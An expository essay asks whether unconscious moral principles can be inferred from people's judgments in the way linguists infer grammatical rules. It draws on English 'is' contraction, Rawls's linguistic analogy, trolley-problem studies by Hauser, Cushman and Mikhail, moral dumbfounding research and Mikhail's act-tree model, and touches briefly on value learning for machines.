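# Can Implicit Moral Principles Be Inferred from Judgments the Way Grammars Are?

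## How linguists infer a grammar, and why morality might be studied the same way

In linguistics, a grammar is a finite set of mostly unconscious rules that determines which of unlimited possible sentences are well formed. Linguists in the tradition Noam Chomsky founded in the 1950s infer these rules from speakers' judgments. They ask speakers whether a sentence sounds right, propose a rule that would explain the answers, and test the rule on more sentences. Since the 1970s, a number of philosophers and psychologists have wanted to study morality the same way, using judgments about acts instead of sentences. A moral grammar is a hypothesised finite set of unconscious rules that determines which of unlimited possible acts a person judges permissible. The idea is also relevant to artificial intelligence, because a machine meant to act on human values needs some way to find out what those values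 are, and people may be no better at stating their moral principles than at stating the rules of their own language.

### A worked example

English speakers often shorten "is" to "'s", so that "Frank is foolish" becomes "Frank's foolish", but they do not shorten "Frank is more foolish than Joe is" to "Frank is more foolish than Joe's". In their chapter *Reviving Rawls' Linguistic Analogy*, Hauser, Young and Cushman (2006) ask how speakers know this. Speakers agree that the second shortening is wrong, but hardly any of them can say why, and no parent or teacher states the rule or lists the exceptions. The chapter also claims that young children never put the short form in the wrong place. This is slightly too strong, because transcripts of young children's speech contain rare slips, though some of these look like unfinished sentences.

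To find the rule, a linguist starts with a guess that fits these sentences. In Hauser's chapter, the guess is that "'s" is too small a unit of sound to stand alone, so another word has to follow it. "Foolish" follows it in "Frank's foolish", but nothing follows it in "than Joe's". The linguist then looks for a sentence on which the guess might fail, such as "I don't know where the party is tonight". "Tonight" comes after "is", so the guess allows "I don't know where the party's tonight", but speakers reject that sentence.

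*The syntactic constraint on English auxiliary contraction* (Hudson, Gisborne and colleagues, 2025) reviews the better rules that linguists have tried since. In 1970 Harold King proposed what linguists now call the Gap Restriction, under which "is" cannot contract right before a gap, a place where the speaker has left a word out or moved it elsewhere. In "than Joe is", the speaker has left out "foolish". In "where the party is tonight", "where" has moved from its usual position after "is" to the front of the clause. The restriction correctly forbids the short form in both. But it also seems to forbid "I don't know how much there's left in the tank", which is good English even though "how much" has moved from the position after "is".

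Other linguists have proposed an explanation based on sound, in which the short form needs a stressed word later in the phrase that completes the verb. This would explain why "What's it doing?" is fine and "What's it?" is not, since "it" carries no stress. Hudson and colleagues reply that this account also depends on syntax. Speakers accept "where the party's happening" and reject "where the party's tonight", and the obvious difference is that "happening" completes the verb (a complement) while "tonight" is an optional addition (an adjunct). Their own proposal, the Following Valent Constraint, is that a subject or a complement must follow the short form, and that adjuncts do not count. They treat "left in the tank" as a complement, so the sentence that was a problem for the Gap Restriction fits their constraint.

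| Sentence with the short form | Speakers | Another word must follow | Gap Restriction | Following Valent Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank's foolish | accept | allows | allows | allows |
| … more foolish than Joe's | reject | forbids | forbids | forbids |
| … where the party's tonight | reject | allows (wrong) | forbids | forbids |
| … how much there's left in the tank | accept | allows | forbids (wrong) | allows |

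Even the last rule doesn't account for every case. "How's it in Boston?" sounds wrong when "it" means the weather or life in general, although a subject follows the verb, and Hudson and colleagues say they can't fully explain how pronouns behave in this position. The phonetician Harold Palmer described the basic restriction in 1924, and a century later linguists still have no generally agreed explanation, even though the restriction concerns one short word and practically every speaker gives the same verdict. Inferring moral rules from verdicts that people dispute will probably take longer.

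### The terms that carry over

Competence is the underlying knowledge that a person's judgments draw on. Performance is what the person says or does, which also depends on attention, emotion, wording and fatigue. Linguists want this distinction because of sentences like "The cat that the dog that the man fed chased meowed". Most people find it unacceptable, yet it repeats a construction that they readily accept in "The cat that the dog chased meowed". Many linguists conclude that the grammar allows the longer sentence and that listeners run out of working memory before they reach the end. This keeps the grammar simpler, but it relies on an assumption about memory that needs separate evidence.

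Operative principles, which produce a person's judgments whether or not the person can state them, also differ from expressed principles, which the person offers as reasons for those judgments. Hauser illustrates the difference with a baseball player running to catch a fly ball. The player may know from school that the ball travels along a parabola, but this doesn't help on the field. The player gets to the right spot through a computation that he or she cannot describe. Hauser thinks the same is true throughout grammar, where the rules people remember from school rarely explain their judgments. Speakers also cannot be judging sentences by recalling ones they have already heard, or simply by checking whether a sentence makes sense. English speakers recognise Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as grammatical, even though it was new when he wrote it and means nothing.

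Chomsky also distinguished three levels of adequacy for theories of language. A theory is observationally adequate if it gives the right judgment for each sentence the linguist has collected, which even a list of the sentences and their judgments would do. It is descriptively adequate if it reaches the right judgments through the principles people actually use, and explanatorily adequate if it also explains how children could acquire those principles from the evidence they have. The Following Valent Constraint gets all four sentences in the table right. Many clumsier rules would too, so this result doesn't prove that English speakers use that particular rule.

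### Rawls's comparison

The political philosopher John Rawls applied this approach to ethics in section 9 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), in a passage Hauser quotes at length. Rawls compares describing people's sense of justice with describing their sense of what is grammatical. Linguists try to state principles "which make the same discriminations as the native speaker", and Rawls observes that this takes theoretical ideas that "far outrun the ad hoc precepts of our explicit grammatical knowledge". He presumes that moral philosophy is in a similar position, and sees no reason to think that common-sense maxims could adequately describe the sense of justice.

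The maxim "Killing is wrong" is about as adequate as a rule in a school grammar. Every culture forbids killing in general, but many if not all recognise cases in which a person may kill. To get the exceptions right, a theory has to account for the act's structure. Hauser compares a mother who gratuitously hits her three-year-old son with a three-year-old who gratuitously hits his mother. Only the arrangement of the parts differs, as in "John kisses Mary" and "Mary kisses John", but most people would condemn the mother and attribute the boy's blow to frustration. Since acts can be combined without limit, no one can have memorised a verdict for each. Hauser suggests that people apply principles with abstract slots for the agent, the intention, the action, the person affected and the consequence. His sample principle makes an act impermissible when the agent intends an action that brings about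 a harm. He says the true principles must be far more complicated.

This approach went against the psychology of the time. Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg, who dominated the study of moral development, treated children's explanations of their verdicts as the main evidence about their morality. Hauser compares this to studying the contraction of "is" by asking a child why one can say "Frank is there" and not "Where Frank's". If the operative principles behind children's verdicts are unconscious, their explanations contain only expressed principles.

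Others turned Rawls's comparison into a research programme. The philosopher Gilbert Harman defended the comparison in 1977. Susan Dwyer, also a philosopher, took it up from 1999 on, asking how children come to know moral distinctions that nobody explains to them. In his 2000 dissertation, John Mikhail began to write out the rules and the descriptions of acts to which they would apply. Hauser added large-scale experiments. The published version of his chapter, Hauser, Young and Cushman (2008), draws on a very large web survey and data from patients with brain damage, and concludes that at least some moral judgments are universal and come from unconscious principles. The approach still has adherents, including Mahlmann, whose *The Mentalist Theory of Ethics and Law* (2023) builds an account of moral and legal thinking around competence and performance.

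A linguist has finished when the rules match speakers' judgments, but Rawls wanted principles of justice that people ought to accept. He let people revise their judgments in light of the principles, and the principles in light of their judgments, until the two agreed. He called this state reflective equilibrium.

### Three claims of different strength

Someone who likens morality to language may be making any of three claims, and an argument for one is easily mistaken for an argument for another. The most modest claim is that moral judgments are useful data, so researchers studying how people think about right and wrong should collect judgments about carefully varied cases as well as ask people for their principles. Even a psychologist who rejects moral rules as an explanation can accept this. Jonathan Haidt, for example, holds that an unconscious emotional reaction causes the judgment and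 that people reason afterwards to justify it. Part of his evidence is "moral dumbfounding", in which adults stand by a judgment for which they can find no sufficient reason, and he could not have noticed this without asking for judgments.

Saying that unconscious rules produce the judgments is a bigger step. Hauser argues that before a person can feel horror at a murder, their mind must work out who did what to whom, whether it was on purpose, and with what result. His minimal claim is that some unconscious analysis of causes and consequences comes before emotion and deliberate reasoning. He expects everyone to grant this, and probably everyone should, but it gives the linguistic comparison little support. The analysis supplies the information a moral rule would need, but it doesn't show that a finite set of moral rules is then applied. Hauser's stronger claim is that the unconscious system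 reaches the verdict by itself, and any emotion follows from the verdict. This could turn out to be false, because it implies that people with damaged emotional circuits should still judge normally, even if they behave badly.

The boldest claim is that all humans share a universal moral grammar, an innate core of such rules that limits how cultures vary. Following Chomsky, Hauser proposes fixed principles and a limited set of switches, or parameters, that each culture sets in its own way. People could have unconscious moral rules even if this claim is false, because they might learn them all in childhood. The usual objection is that children encounter too little evidence to do so.

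Hauser says that a child is born knowing the principle behind the short form of "is" in English, and that no language can violate such an inborn principle. But the principle as he words it fails on "where the party's tonight". Hudson and colleagues, whose rule does better, believe that it holds in English and, as far as they know, in no other language. If they are right, English-speaking children learn the rule from experience, perhaps with the help of something more general that is inborn, even though nobody teaches it to them and they will never be able to state it. So a rule can be unconscious and untaught without being innate, and the same could be true of moral rules.

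### Value learning and the steps of an inference

Value learning means building a machine that infers what people value from their choices, judgments or other behaviour, instead of working from a list that its designers supply. Such a list would have to come from people's expressed principles. If Rawls and Hauser are right, it would, like a school grammar, work for familiar cases and fail on others, and the designers might not find out until one of those others came up. The machine would have to infer the operative principles from people's verdicts, as a linguist infers a grammar from speakers' judgments. Whether the principles are innate hardly matters for this purpose, except that an innate core would leave the machine fewer candidates to search. It matters much more that there are rules at all and that the machine finds the right ones. It will have to handle situations that nobody has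 judged, and a rule that is only observationally adequate may fail there, as the first guess about "'s" did.

Two of Hauser's remarks suggest that moral principles may be harder to infer than grammatical rules. He says people have no ready intuitions about some matters, such as stem-cell research, until they have learned the details and reasoned about them, so there may not yet be any judgments to infer principles from. He also thinks that people who learn what their moral principles are may start to use them consciously. Linguists who discover a rule of syntax keep talking as they did before, but a person who learns which principle lies behind a moral judgment may decide to apply it more widely or to drop it.

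Inferring rules from judgments involves much the same work whether a linguist, a psychologist or a machine does it. The investigator has to collect judgments on cases that differ in as few respects as possible, such as "where the party's happening" and "where the party's tonight". In morality, the best-known cases involve runaway trolleys. The investigator also has to describe the cases in terms that a rule can use. No one could have stated the Following Valent Constraint without distinguishing complements from adjuncts, and a moral rule similarly needs a structural description that represents an act in terms of goals, means, side effects, causes and circumstances. Several sets of rules may fit all the available judgments equally well, which philosophers call underdetermination, so the investigator needs grounds for preferring one set. Some judgments will result from slips of attention or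 effects of wording, and the investigator has to exclude these before treating the rest as evidence of what people know. The investigator also has to explain how a learner, whether a child or a program, could get from a limited number of cases to the rules.

Grammatical rules also vary between dialects. Scots has a construction for pointing out where something is, and "is" contracts in it under somewhat different conditions. Hudson and colleagues can describe this with a minor change to their rule for the rest of English. Proponents of a universal moral grammar expect moral differences between cultures to be minor variations of this kind.

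## The judgments: what trolley experiments collect

A psychologist looking for a moral grammar tells people a short story and asks whether an act in it is permissible, much as a linguist asks about sentences. Most of these stories belong to the trolley problem, a family of thought experiments that the philosopher Philippa Foot started in 1967 and Judith Jarvis Thomson later extended. A runaway vehicle is about to kill five people, and someone can save them by doing something that kills one. People usually allow some of these acts and forbid others, and Hauser points out that no simple rule produces this pattern. A ban on killing would forbid them all, and a rule to save as many people as possible would allow them all.

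### The four cases

Denise is a passenger on a train whose brakes have failed and whose driver has fainted. Five people are on the track ahead, and the banks are too steep for them to climb in time. She can turn the train onto a side track, where it will kill one person. Frank is on a footbridge, watching an out-of-control train approach five people. Only a very heavy weight could stop it, and the only one available is a large man with a backpack. Frank can shove him off the bridge.

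Ned and Oscar each stand next to a switch that would send the train onto a side track that loops back to the main one. Ned's side track has a man on it who is heavy enough to slow the train, which would give the five time to escape. Oscar's has a heavy object that would slow the train, and a man happens to be standing in front of it. Both throw the switch, and one man dies in each case. But Ned needs the train to hit the man, whereas Oscar's plan would still work if the man weren't there.

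The researchers wrote the stories of Ned and Oscar to isolate whether the death is a means to saving the five or only a side effect. The principle of double effect depends on this distinction. It holds that causing a harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good can be permissible, even if causing the same harm as a means would be wrong. Denise and Frank differ in this way too, but also in two others. Frank uses physical force on his victim, while Denise touches nobody. Frank also puts the man in a new danger, while Denise redirects an existing one. Different verdicts on Denise and Frank therefore can't show which of the three features matters.

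### The first experiments and the Moral Sense Test

In *Toward a Universal Moral Grammar*, Mikhail, Sorrentino and Spelke (1998) presented stories of this kind to 125 people aged 18 to 60. Men and women largely agreed on which acts were permissible. But participants gave widely different principles to explain their verdicts, and consistently failed to state the ones that would account for them. They often seemed puzzled by how strong their intuitions were, and by how a small change in a story could shift them. The published account is a one-page abstract with no percentages, so readers can't tell how strong the pattern was.

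Hauser's group at Harvard collected judgments through a website called the Moral Sense Test. Each visitor read three dilemmas and a control story with no conflict, such as one about switching a train to an empty track, and said whether the act was permissible. *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007) covers about 5,000 visitors from September 2003 to January 2004. They came from 120 countries, but 2,218 of the 2,646 people in the comparison of Denise and Frank were from the United States. The main results include only each person's first judgment, because people may adjust later answers to be consistent with earlier ones. Of the people who judged Denise's act first, 89% called it permissible. The figures were 11% for Frank's act, 56% for Ned's and 72% for Oscar's.

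Hauser's chapter, which he and his co-authors wrote before the journal report came out, has slightly different figures, including 55% for Ned. It reports the two effects as about 2.07 and 0.32 in Cohen's d, which expresses a difference in units of the spread of the answers (by convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large). The journal report uses another measure, w, and its values of 0.78 and 0.17 are equivalent to a d of about 2.50 and 0.34. In the chapter, every demographic group distinguished significantly between Denise and Frank except Ireland, which had 16 people and a result just short of significance. The journal report omits Ireland and finds the difference in all 36 groups it lists. The report's table also shows 90% of men permitting Frank's act, which must be a misprint, since only 11% of the whole sample did.

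*Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018), a project in which many laboratories repeated published psychology experiments, retested both pairs on a much larger scale. The effect for Denise and Frank was about half as large as in the original study but still very large (d = 1.35). It was somewhat smaller among people who had already seen the trolley problem (1.20) than among those who hadn't (1.47). The effect for Ned and Oscar was also smaller than in the original study, at 0.25.

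| Case | The one death is | Physical force on the victim | Permitted, Hauser and colleagues | Permitted, Klein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denise | a side effect | no | 89% | 71% |
| Frank | a means | yes | 11% | 17% |
| Oscar | a side effect | no | 72% | 64% |
| Ned | a means | no | 56% | 53% |

### How much Ned and Oscar can show

The contrast between Denise and Frank is robust but has several possible explanations. The Ned and Oscar cases were meant to settle which one is right, but the evidence from them is much weaker. Most people permit Ned's act, although philosophers who accept double effect would expect them to forbid it. *Moral Judgment and Deontology* (May 2014) reviews the objections, one of which is that double effect should produce a similar difference in judgments for both pairs. The share of people who permit the act differs by nearly 80 percentage points between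 Denise and Frank, but by only 16 between Ned and Oscar. If the distinction between means and side effects accounts for 16 points, something else probably accounts for most of the remaining gap between Denise and Frank.

Another objection is to the wording. The psychologists Michael Waldmann and Jörn Dieterich suggested that the phrase "the heavy object is a man" in Ned's story makes the victim sound less than human. The two stories also differ in ways unrelated to means and side effects. Oscar's driver faints, and his train is "rushing" towards the five men and "moving so fast" that they can't get away. Ned's driver doesn't faint, and there is no mention of the train's speed. These differences appear in Hauser and colleagues' own appendix, although they describe the texts as identical apart from the critical difference. Klein's project used the same two stories, so its result confirms that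 people respond to them differently but doesn't show why. May reports that Joshua Greene and colleagues wrote their own closely similar versions in 2009 and found no significant difference. Other experiments, with other stories, have found that people judge harm as a means more harshly than harm as a side effect, though often only slightly. May thinks there is some support for a modest principle that, other things being equal, harm as a means is worse.

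The percentages also describe groups, whereas a grammar belongs to a person. A gap of 16 points could arise if one person in six distinguished between Ned and Oscar and everyone else gave the same verdict on both. When people judged the two cases in one sitting, only 5.8% judged them differently. Hauser and colleagues suspect that reading two such similar stories together pushes people towards the same answer. So they wrote to people who had seen only one story and asked about the other, on average 20 weeks later (the chapter says "a few weeks"). Of the 207 who replied, 33% permitted Oscar's act and forbade Ned's. But the researchers had contacted only people who had forbidden Ned's act or permitted Oscar's, so nobody in this group could have shown the opposite pattern. Some of the 33% may have been applying the distinction and others may just have answered a hard question differently five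 months later, and there is no way to tell how many did each.

### Which principles people can state

The researchers then asked people to explain their verdicts. They counted an explanation as sufficient if it named any factual difference between the two stories as the reason for the judgment. By this generous standard, even the agent's sex would have counted. Of the 597 responses from people who had permitted Denise's act and forbidden Frank's, they set aside 267 that were blank or relied on something not in the story, such as that a man's body can't stop a train or that the five would hear it coming. Of the other 330, 30% were sufficient. The chapter reports this as 30% "of subjects", but it is only about 17% of the 597. Some of the rest called their judgment a gut feeling. Others said that five lives outweigh one in Denise's case and that killing is wrong in Frank's, without explaining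 why the first reason didn't apply to Frank or the second to Denise.

People who had read some moral philosophy gave a sufficient explanation more often (41%) than the others (27%). For Ned and Oscar, the chapter's figure of 13% comes from three people out of 23. The other 45 of the original 68 were left out because at least one of the two coders thought they had left the answer blank or added assumptions. With so few answers left, the true rate could be anywhere from 2% to 34%.

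*The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment* (Cushman, Young and Hauser, 2006) reports a more systematic study, in which 332 people rated 32 stories on a scale from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory). The stories formed 18 pairs, six for each of three principles. The action principle is that harm caused by action is worse than the same harm caused by omission. The intention principle is that harm caused as a means to a goal is worse than harm caused as a side effect. The contact principle is that harm caused through physical contact with the victim is worse than harm caused without it.

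In one story, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man from a footbridge into the path of a boxcar, which saves five people. The researchers compared him with Jeff, who refrains from pulling a lever that would stop the man from falling, to test the action principle; with Frank, who pushes the man, to test the contact principle; and with Dennis, whose lever diverts the boxcar and drops the man in front of it only as a side effect, to test the intention principle. The ratings differed significantly in the expected direction in 17 of the 18 pairs, but many of the differences were small. In four of the six intention pairs, the average difference was 0.3 points or less.

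Participants then explained up to five of the differences in their own ratings. The percentages below cover all six pairs for each principle, and an explanation could fall into more than one column.

| Principle | Sufficient explanation | Unsure how to explain | Denied any moral difference | Claimed a mistake or added facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 81% | 5% | 2% | 10% |
| Contact | 60% | 4% | 13% | 32% |
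| Intention | 32% | 22% | 17% | 29% |

Most people could state the action principle, but most could not state the intention principle. Many could state the contact principle but didn't want to endorse it. One participant felt "fooled by the line-pulling seeming more passive than the man-pushing". Cushman and colleagues conclude that some moral principles are available to conscious reasoning and others aren't. This conflicts with Kohlberg's assumption that people judge by the principles they cite, and with Mikhail's proposal that a single unconscious mechanism, similar to the one for syntax, produces all such judgments. Cushman and colleagues use "principle" to mean only a factor that consistently changes people's verdicts, and they make no assumption about the mental process that makes people sensitive to it.

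### From "cannot explain" to "follows an unconscious rule"

Their caution is justified, because people who can't explain a difference between two verdicts may, for example, be following an unconscious rule or, as Haidt thinks, reacting emotionally. Hauser and colleagues argue that an emotional reaction to physical violence can't explain why some people treat Ned and Oscar differently, since both only throw a switch. This is a good argument against that version of the emotional account, but it relies on the weaker of the two pairs.

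People may also have reasons they don't mention. Haidt's best-known evidence that people lack reasons comes from interviews with 31 American students about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who sleep together once, use two forms of contraception, enjoy it and keep it secret. At first, 20% of the students thought this was OK. After an interviewer had argued against their reasons, 32% did, and the rest still condemned the act.

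Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that such students don't believe the story. They asked 24 students to rate how believable it was that the siblings' relationship would not suffer, and the average rating was 25 out of 100. They then interviewed 28 students, using a format modelled on Haidt's. Of the 21 who condemned the act, 15 chose the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. Yet all 21 expected bad consequences for the siblings or for people close to them. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency, most said they had felt pressure to drop these reasons, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm were possible. In a third study, with 53 students, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who believed the story and held that breaking a moral norm is wrong only if it harms someone. Fourteen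 met both conditions, and four of them had condemned the act. After an interview, only one still condemned it and could not resolve the contradiction.

McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017), in *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, found the effect more often. When they counted only people who admitted to having no reason, the rate was 20% among students and 16% among online participants. It rose to 32% and 24% when they added people who wrote only that the act was wrong. They also note that the original demonstration never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal and that nobody had directly replicated it. Their rates are higher than Royzman's partly because Royzman's team excluded anyone who doubted that the act was harmless, whatever that person said about having reasons. Some people probably condemn acts without having a reason, but they seem to be a minority, and far fewer than 68%.

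The trolley studies are less open to this objection in one respect, because no interviewer argued with the participants, who only had to say how two stories differed. Cushman and colleagues point out that Haidt asked a harder question. Someone who condemns Julie and Mark may be knowingly applying the principle that incest is wrong but be unable to say why it is wrong. Similarly, a person could know that she judges harmful actions more severely than harmful omissions but have no idea how to defend this. The comparison with grammar requires only that people can't state the principle, not that they can't defend it.

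In another respect Royzman's objection applies directly. Nearly half of the explanations for Denise and Frank, and about two thirds of those for Ned and Oscar, were blank or added assumptions. If people doubted that a man's body could stop a train when they judged Frank, they had a good reason for their verdict, but they were judging a different case from the one the researchers intended. Hauser's group suspects that people make up these assumptions afterwards because they can't account for their answers. Cushman and colleagues have some evidence for this. People claimed a mistake or added a fact in 9% of the pairs they judged for the intention principle and 9% for the contact principle, but only 5% for the action principle, even though some of the same stories appeared in the comparisons for different principles. So people probably invented some of these explanations, but this doesn't show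 that they invented all of them, and discarding so many answers makes the 30% hard to interpret.

Finally, a person who finds two cases equally difficult may permit one act and forbid the other by chance. They will then struggle to say why, because no principle lay behind the difference. This is a particular worry for the Ned and Oscar cases, but less so for Cushman's comparison of principles, because the principles still differed after the researchers allowed for how far apart the ratings were.

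People's failure to explain their judgments is therefore evidence that the principles they offer are often not the ones behind those judgments. It doesn't show that a rule lies behind them. To show that, someone has to propose a rule and test whether it predicts people's judgments about new cases, as linguists did for the short form of "is".

### Compared with judgments about sentences

For a long time, many linguists used their own judgments and those of a few colleagues as data, and critics doubted that ordinary speakers would agree. Jon Sprouse and Diogo Almeida retested the examples in a standard syntax textbook on hundreds of untrained speakers, and nearly all of the textbook's judgments held up. With Carson Schütze, they then did the same for a random sample of examples from a leading journal, and almost as large a share held up.

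The contrast between Denise and Frank is about as dependable as a textbook example in syntax. Its direction is the same in study after study, and large majorities permit one act and forbid the other. The contrast between Ned and Oscar is smaller. Hauser and colleagues calculated that detecting it reliably takes about 400 people, and a majority permits both acts. May notes that rating scales like Cushman's can also pick up small differences that are weak evidence of where people draw the line between right and wrong. For example, people may still judge both acts permissible, or both forbidden, after a shift of 0.3 of a point.

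Researchers also have far less data on moral judgments than on grammar. A syntax textbook contains hundreds of examples from across the language, while Cushman's 18 pairs all involve trading one harm for another. A linguist can also describe one speaker's grammar by asking that speaker about hundreds of sentences, but the main results of the Moral Sense Test use a single verdict from each person, because earlier stories can influence later answers. Cushman's study collected 30 usable verdicts from each participant, which makes it the better model for describing what one person knows, but its published results are averages over the whole group.

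### What the stories leave out

Hauser and colleagues defend artificial cases by comparing them to the artificial sentences that linguists use. Nobody has a personal attachment to characters like Denise or Oscar, and the researcher can change one detail at a time. Hauser and colleagues accept that such cases cover only a fragment of moral psychology, and that their research is about how people judge acts, not how people behave.

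Trolley stories leave out a lot by design. The people in them are strangers, so nobody has a duty as a parent, friend or employee, and nobody has made a promise. There are only two options, although some participants wanted a third, such as the agent sacrificing himself. The outcome of each option is also stated as certain. In real life, a person deciding whether to push someone in front of a train could not be sure that it would stop. Verdicts on cases without risk can't show how people weigh a small chance of a great harm against a large chance of a lesser one.

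Hauser and his co-authors also used some cases closer to ordinary life. In one, John is driving his new convertible, which has white leather seats, when he comes across a man at the roadside with a bleeding leg. Taking the man to hospital would save the leg but cost John $200 in repairs to the seats. The question is whether John may drive on. Unlike the four trolley stories, such cases test how much people think someone must give up to help another person.

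Some patterns extend beyond life and death. According to May, Natalie Gold and colleagues found that people also distinguish between diverting a threat and using a person to stop it when the harm is financial loss, injury or emotional distress. Other patterns don't extend as well. People tend to excuse someone who harms another by accident, but they tend to object to incest even when the couple didn't know they were related. An investigator who had studied only cases of harm would conclude that accidents are generally excusable, and would wrongly predict that people excuse unknowing incest.

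## From a story to a verdict: Mikhail's formal model

John Mikhail, who teaches law at Georgetown University, has written the most detailed moral grammar so far. It consists of definitions and rules that should lead from the text of a trolley story to the verdict most people give. The full version is in the chapter *Moral Grammar and Intuitive Jurisprudence* of his book *Elements of Moral Cognition* (Mikhail, 2011).

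The book covers twelve stories, including Ned's and Oscar's. Two others, Ian's and Hank's, closely resemble Frank's and Denise's, although Hank is a bystander instead of a passenger. The slides of a later lecture, *Machine Learning and Human Cognition* (Mikhail, 2017), report a chi-square of 29.0 for 40 people for this pair, a figure the 1998 abstract left out. If 20 people judged each story, the chi-square would have this value if 19 permitted Hank's act and 2 permitted Ian's.

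### Why the mind must add something to the story

Mikhail argues that people can't be recalling a verdict for each act they judge, because they can judge any number of new ones. He concludes that the mind must contain a finite set of rules for producing verdicts, just as linguists conclude that it must contain one for producing sentences. In a review of *Elements of Moral Cognition*, the philosopher Mark Phelan sets out this argument and notes that Rawls only alluded to it, in a single sentence.

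The argument rules out a mental list of verdicts, but it is compatible with almost any recipe for producing them. A bathroom scale can weigh any number of objects it has never weighed before, and it has no grammar. A person who compared each new act with the most similar one they remembered could also judge any number of new acts. To establish that the recipe is a grammar, Mikhail has to show that verdicts depend on how the parts of an act fit together.

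He therefore also argues from what the stories leave out. Denise's story describes a train, a side track and some people in danger. It doesn't label the man's death a side effect, or mention whether Denise means well or whether the man has agreed to be hit. If people's verdicts depend on such things, their minds must add them. Listeners do something similar with "where the party's tonight", because nothing in the sound of the sentence marks "tonight" as an adjunct. But the argument works only if the verdicts do depend on things the text leaves out. If they depend on something it mentions, such as a shove, the mind has less to add.

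In his lecture, Mikhail quotes the neuroscientist David Marr, who separated three questions about any system that processes information: what it has to compute, what procedure it uses, and what physical parts carry out that procedure. Mikhail's model addresses the first question. Its stages show which things a person must work out before others, but the stages need not be separate events in the brain.

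### From the words to an act tree

The model has three components. Deontic rules determine which acts are forbidden, permitted or obligatory. Structural descriptions represent acts in a form the rules can apply to. Conversion rules turn a text or a witnessed scene into a structural description. According to Phelan, the conversion has five stages. Demont (2013), in *John Mikhail on Moral Intuitions*, adds a preliminary one, in which the mind picks out the relevant descriptions of the action. For example, Denise throws a switch, but she also moves her arm and probably makes a noise, neither of which matters to the verdict.

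First, the reader puts the events in chronological order, however the text presents them. Denise throws the switch, the train turns, it hits the man, and he dies. The reader also needs a second sequence for the alternative, in which Denise does nothing and the train hits the five.

The next stage uses background knowledge about trains and bodies to turn the sequence into a chain of causes and effects. "Killing the man", for example, becomes causing the train to hit him and thereby causing him to die. The reader then marks each effect as good or bad, counting a death as bad and preventing one as good. Because the five will die if Denise does nothing, turning the train has a good effect as well as a bad one.

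The fourth stage supplies intentions, which the stories seldom mention. Unless there is evidence to the contrary, the reader presumes that the agent is, in Mikhail's words (quoted by Phelan), "a person of good will who pursues good and avoids evil". Denise's goal must then be to save the five. Whatever she does on the causal path to that goal is a means, and effects off the path are side effects. A harm on the path is therefore a means even though the reader presumes that the agent's goal is good.

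Finally, the reader identifies certain events as wrongs of a kind that lawyers would recognise, mainly battery and homicide.

The result is an act tree, a type of diagram Mikhail adapted from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. Its trunk leads from the agent's first movement, through the means, to the goal, and the side effects branch off it.

### The rules

The prohibition of battery forbids purposely or knowingly causing contact with another person's body without that person's consent. The contact can be indirect, so a person can commit battery with a train. In the definition Demont quotes, consent may be "express, implied or hypothetical". Someone who drags an unconscious stranger out of the path of a train does not commit battery, because the stranger would have consented.

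The prohibition of homicide bars a person from purposely or knowingly killing another. The rescue principle requires a person to prevent a death or another serious harm when they can easily do so without endangering themselves or breaking a more important rule.

The principle of double effect permits an act that the two prohibitions would otherwise forbid if it meets four conditions. The agent must not directly intend the forbidden act, and must directly intend the good effects but not the bad ones. The good effects must outweigh the bad, and there must be no morally preferable alternative. Directly intending something means intending it as an end or a means, so we can check the first two conditions by looking at what is on the trunk of the act tree.

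### Frank and Denise

The lecture slides show both trees with a time for each event. In the tables below, time 0 is the moment of the main action, and m, n, o and p stand for unspecified lengths of time. This is Frank's tree:

| Time | What Frank does | Wrong | Place in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| −m | touches the man | battery | means |
| 0 | throws the man | battery | means |
| n | causes the train to hit the man | battery | means |
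| n + o | prevents the train from killing the five | none | end |
| n + p | causes the man's death | homicide | side effect |

And this is Denise's:

| Time | What Denise does | Wrong | Place in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | throws the switch | none | means |
| n | turns the train | none | means |
| n | prevents the train from killing the five | none | end |
| n + o | causes the train to hit the man | battery | side effect |
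| n + o + p | causes the man's death | homicide | side effect |

Both knowingly commit battery and homicide, so both need an exception. Frank doesn't qualify, because there are three batteries on the trunk of his act tree and the first condition of double effect allows none. It makes no difference that five lives outweigh one. The rescue principle doesn't give him an exception either, since it doesn't require anyone to break a more important rule.

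Denise meets all four conditions. The trunk of her act tree contains only a switch, a train and a rescue. She intends to save the five and doesn't intend the harm to the one, five deaths are worse than one, and the story offers no better option. So her act is permissible. Whether the rescue principle also makes it obligatory depends on whether the prohibition of homicide still outranks that principle once double effect has made an exception to the prohibition. The experimenters mostly avoided this question by asking only what was permissible.

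### Ned and Oscar

Oscar's case separates double effect from a simpler rule that the trees on the slides suggest, a rule against committing battery first and rescuing afterwards. The two rules give the same verdicts on Frank and Denise, because every battery in Frank's tree comes before the rescue and the battery in Denise's comes after it. In Oscar's case, the man on the side track stands in front of the heavy object, so the train hits him before it reaches the object that slows it. The battery comes before the rescue, as in Frank's case, but contributes nothing to it. The order of events isn't enough to show this, so the reader has to work out that the train would slow down even if the man were absent.

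Ned's and Oscar's trees both start with throwing the switch and turning the train. In Oscar's tree, the trunk continues with causing the train to hit the object, and hitting the man is on a branch. In Ned's tree, the trunk continues with causing the train to hit the man, which is a battery.

| | Frank | Denise | Ned | Oscar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What saves the five | a man's body | the turn onto the side track | a man's body | a heavy object |
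| Battery | means | side effect | means | side effect |
| Homicide | side effect | side effect | side effect | side effect |
| Verdict under the model | forbidden | permitted | forbidden | permitted |

The model gives the majority verdict for Frank, Denise and Oscar. Whether it does so for Ned depends on the data. In the figures Phelan cites, 52% of participants said Ned's act was forbidden, and Mikhail takes the more common answer as the considered judgment that a moral grammar has to explain. Phelan calls this step dubious when the majority is so small, especially since it gives the answer that double effect requires. The two larger studies, Hauser's and Klein's, found that small majorities considered the act permissible. By Mikhail's own standard, their data count against the model in this case.

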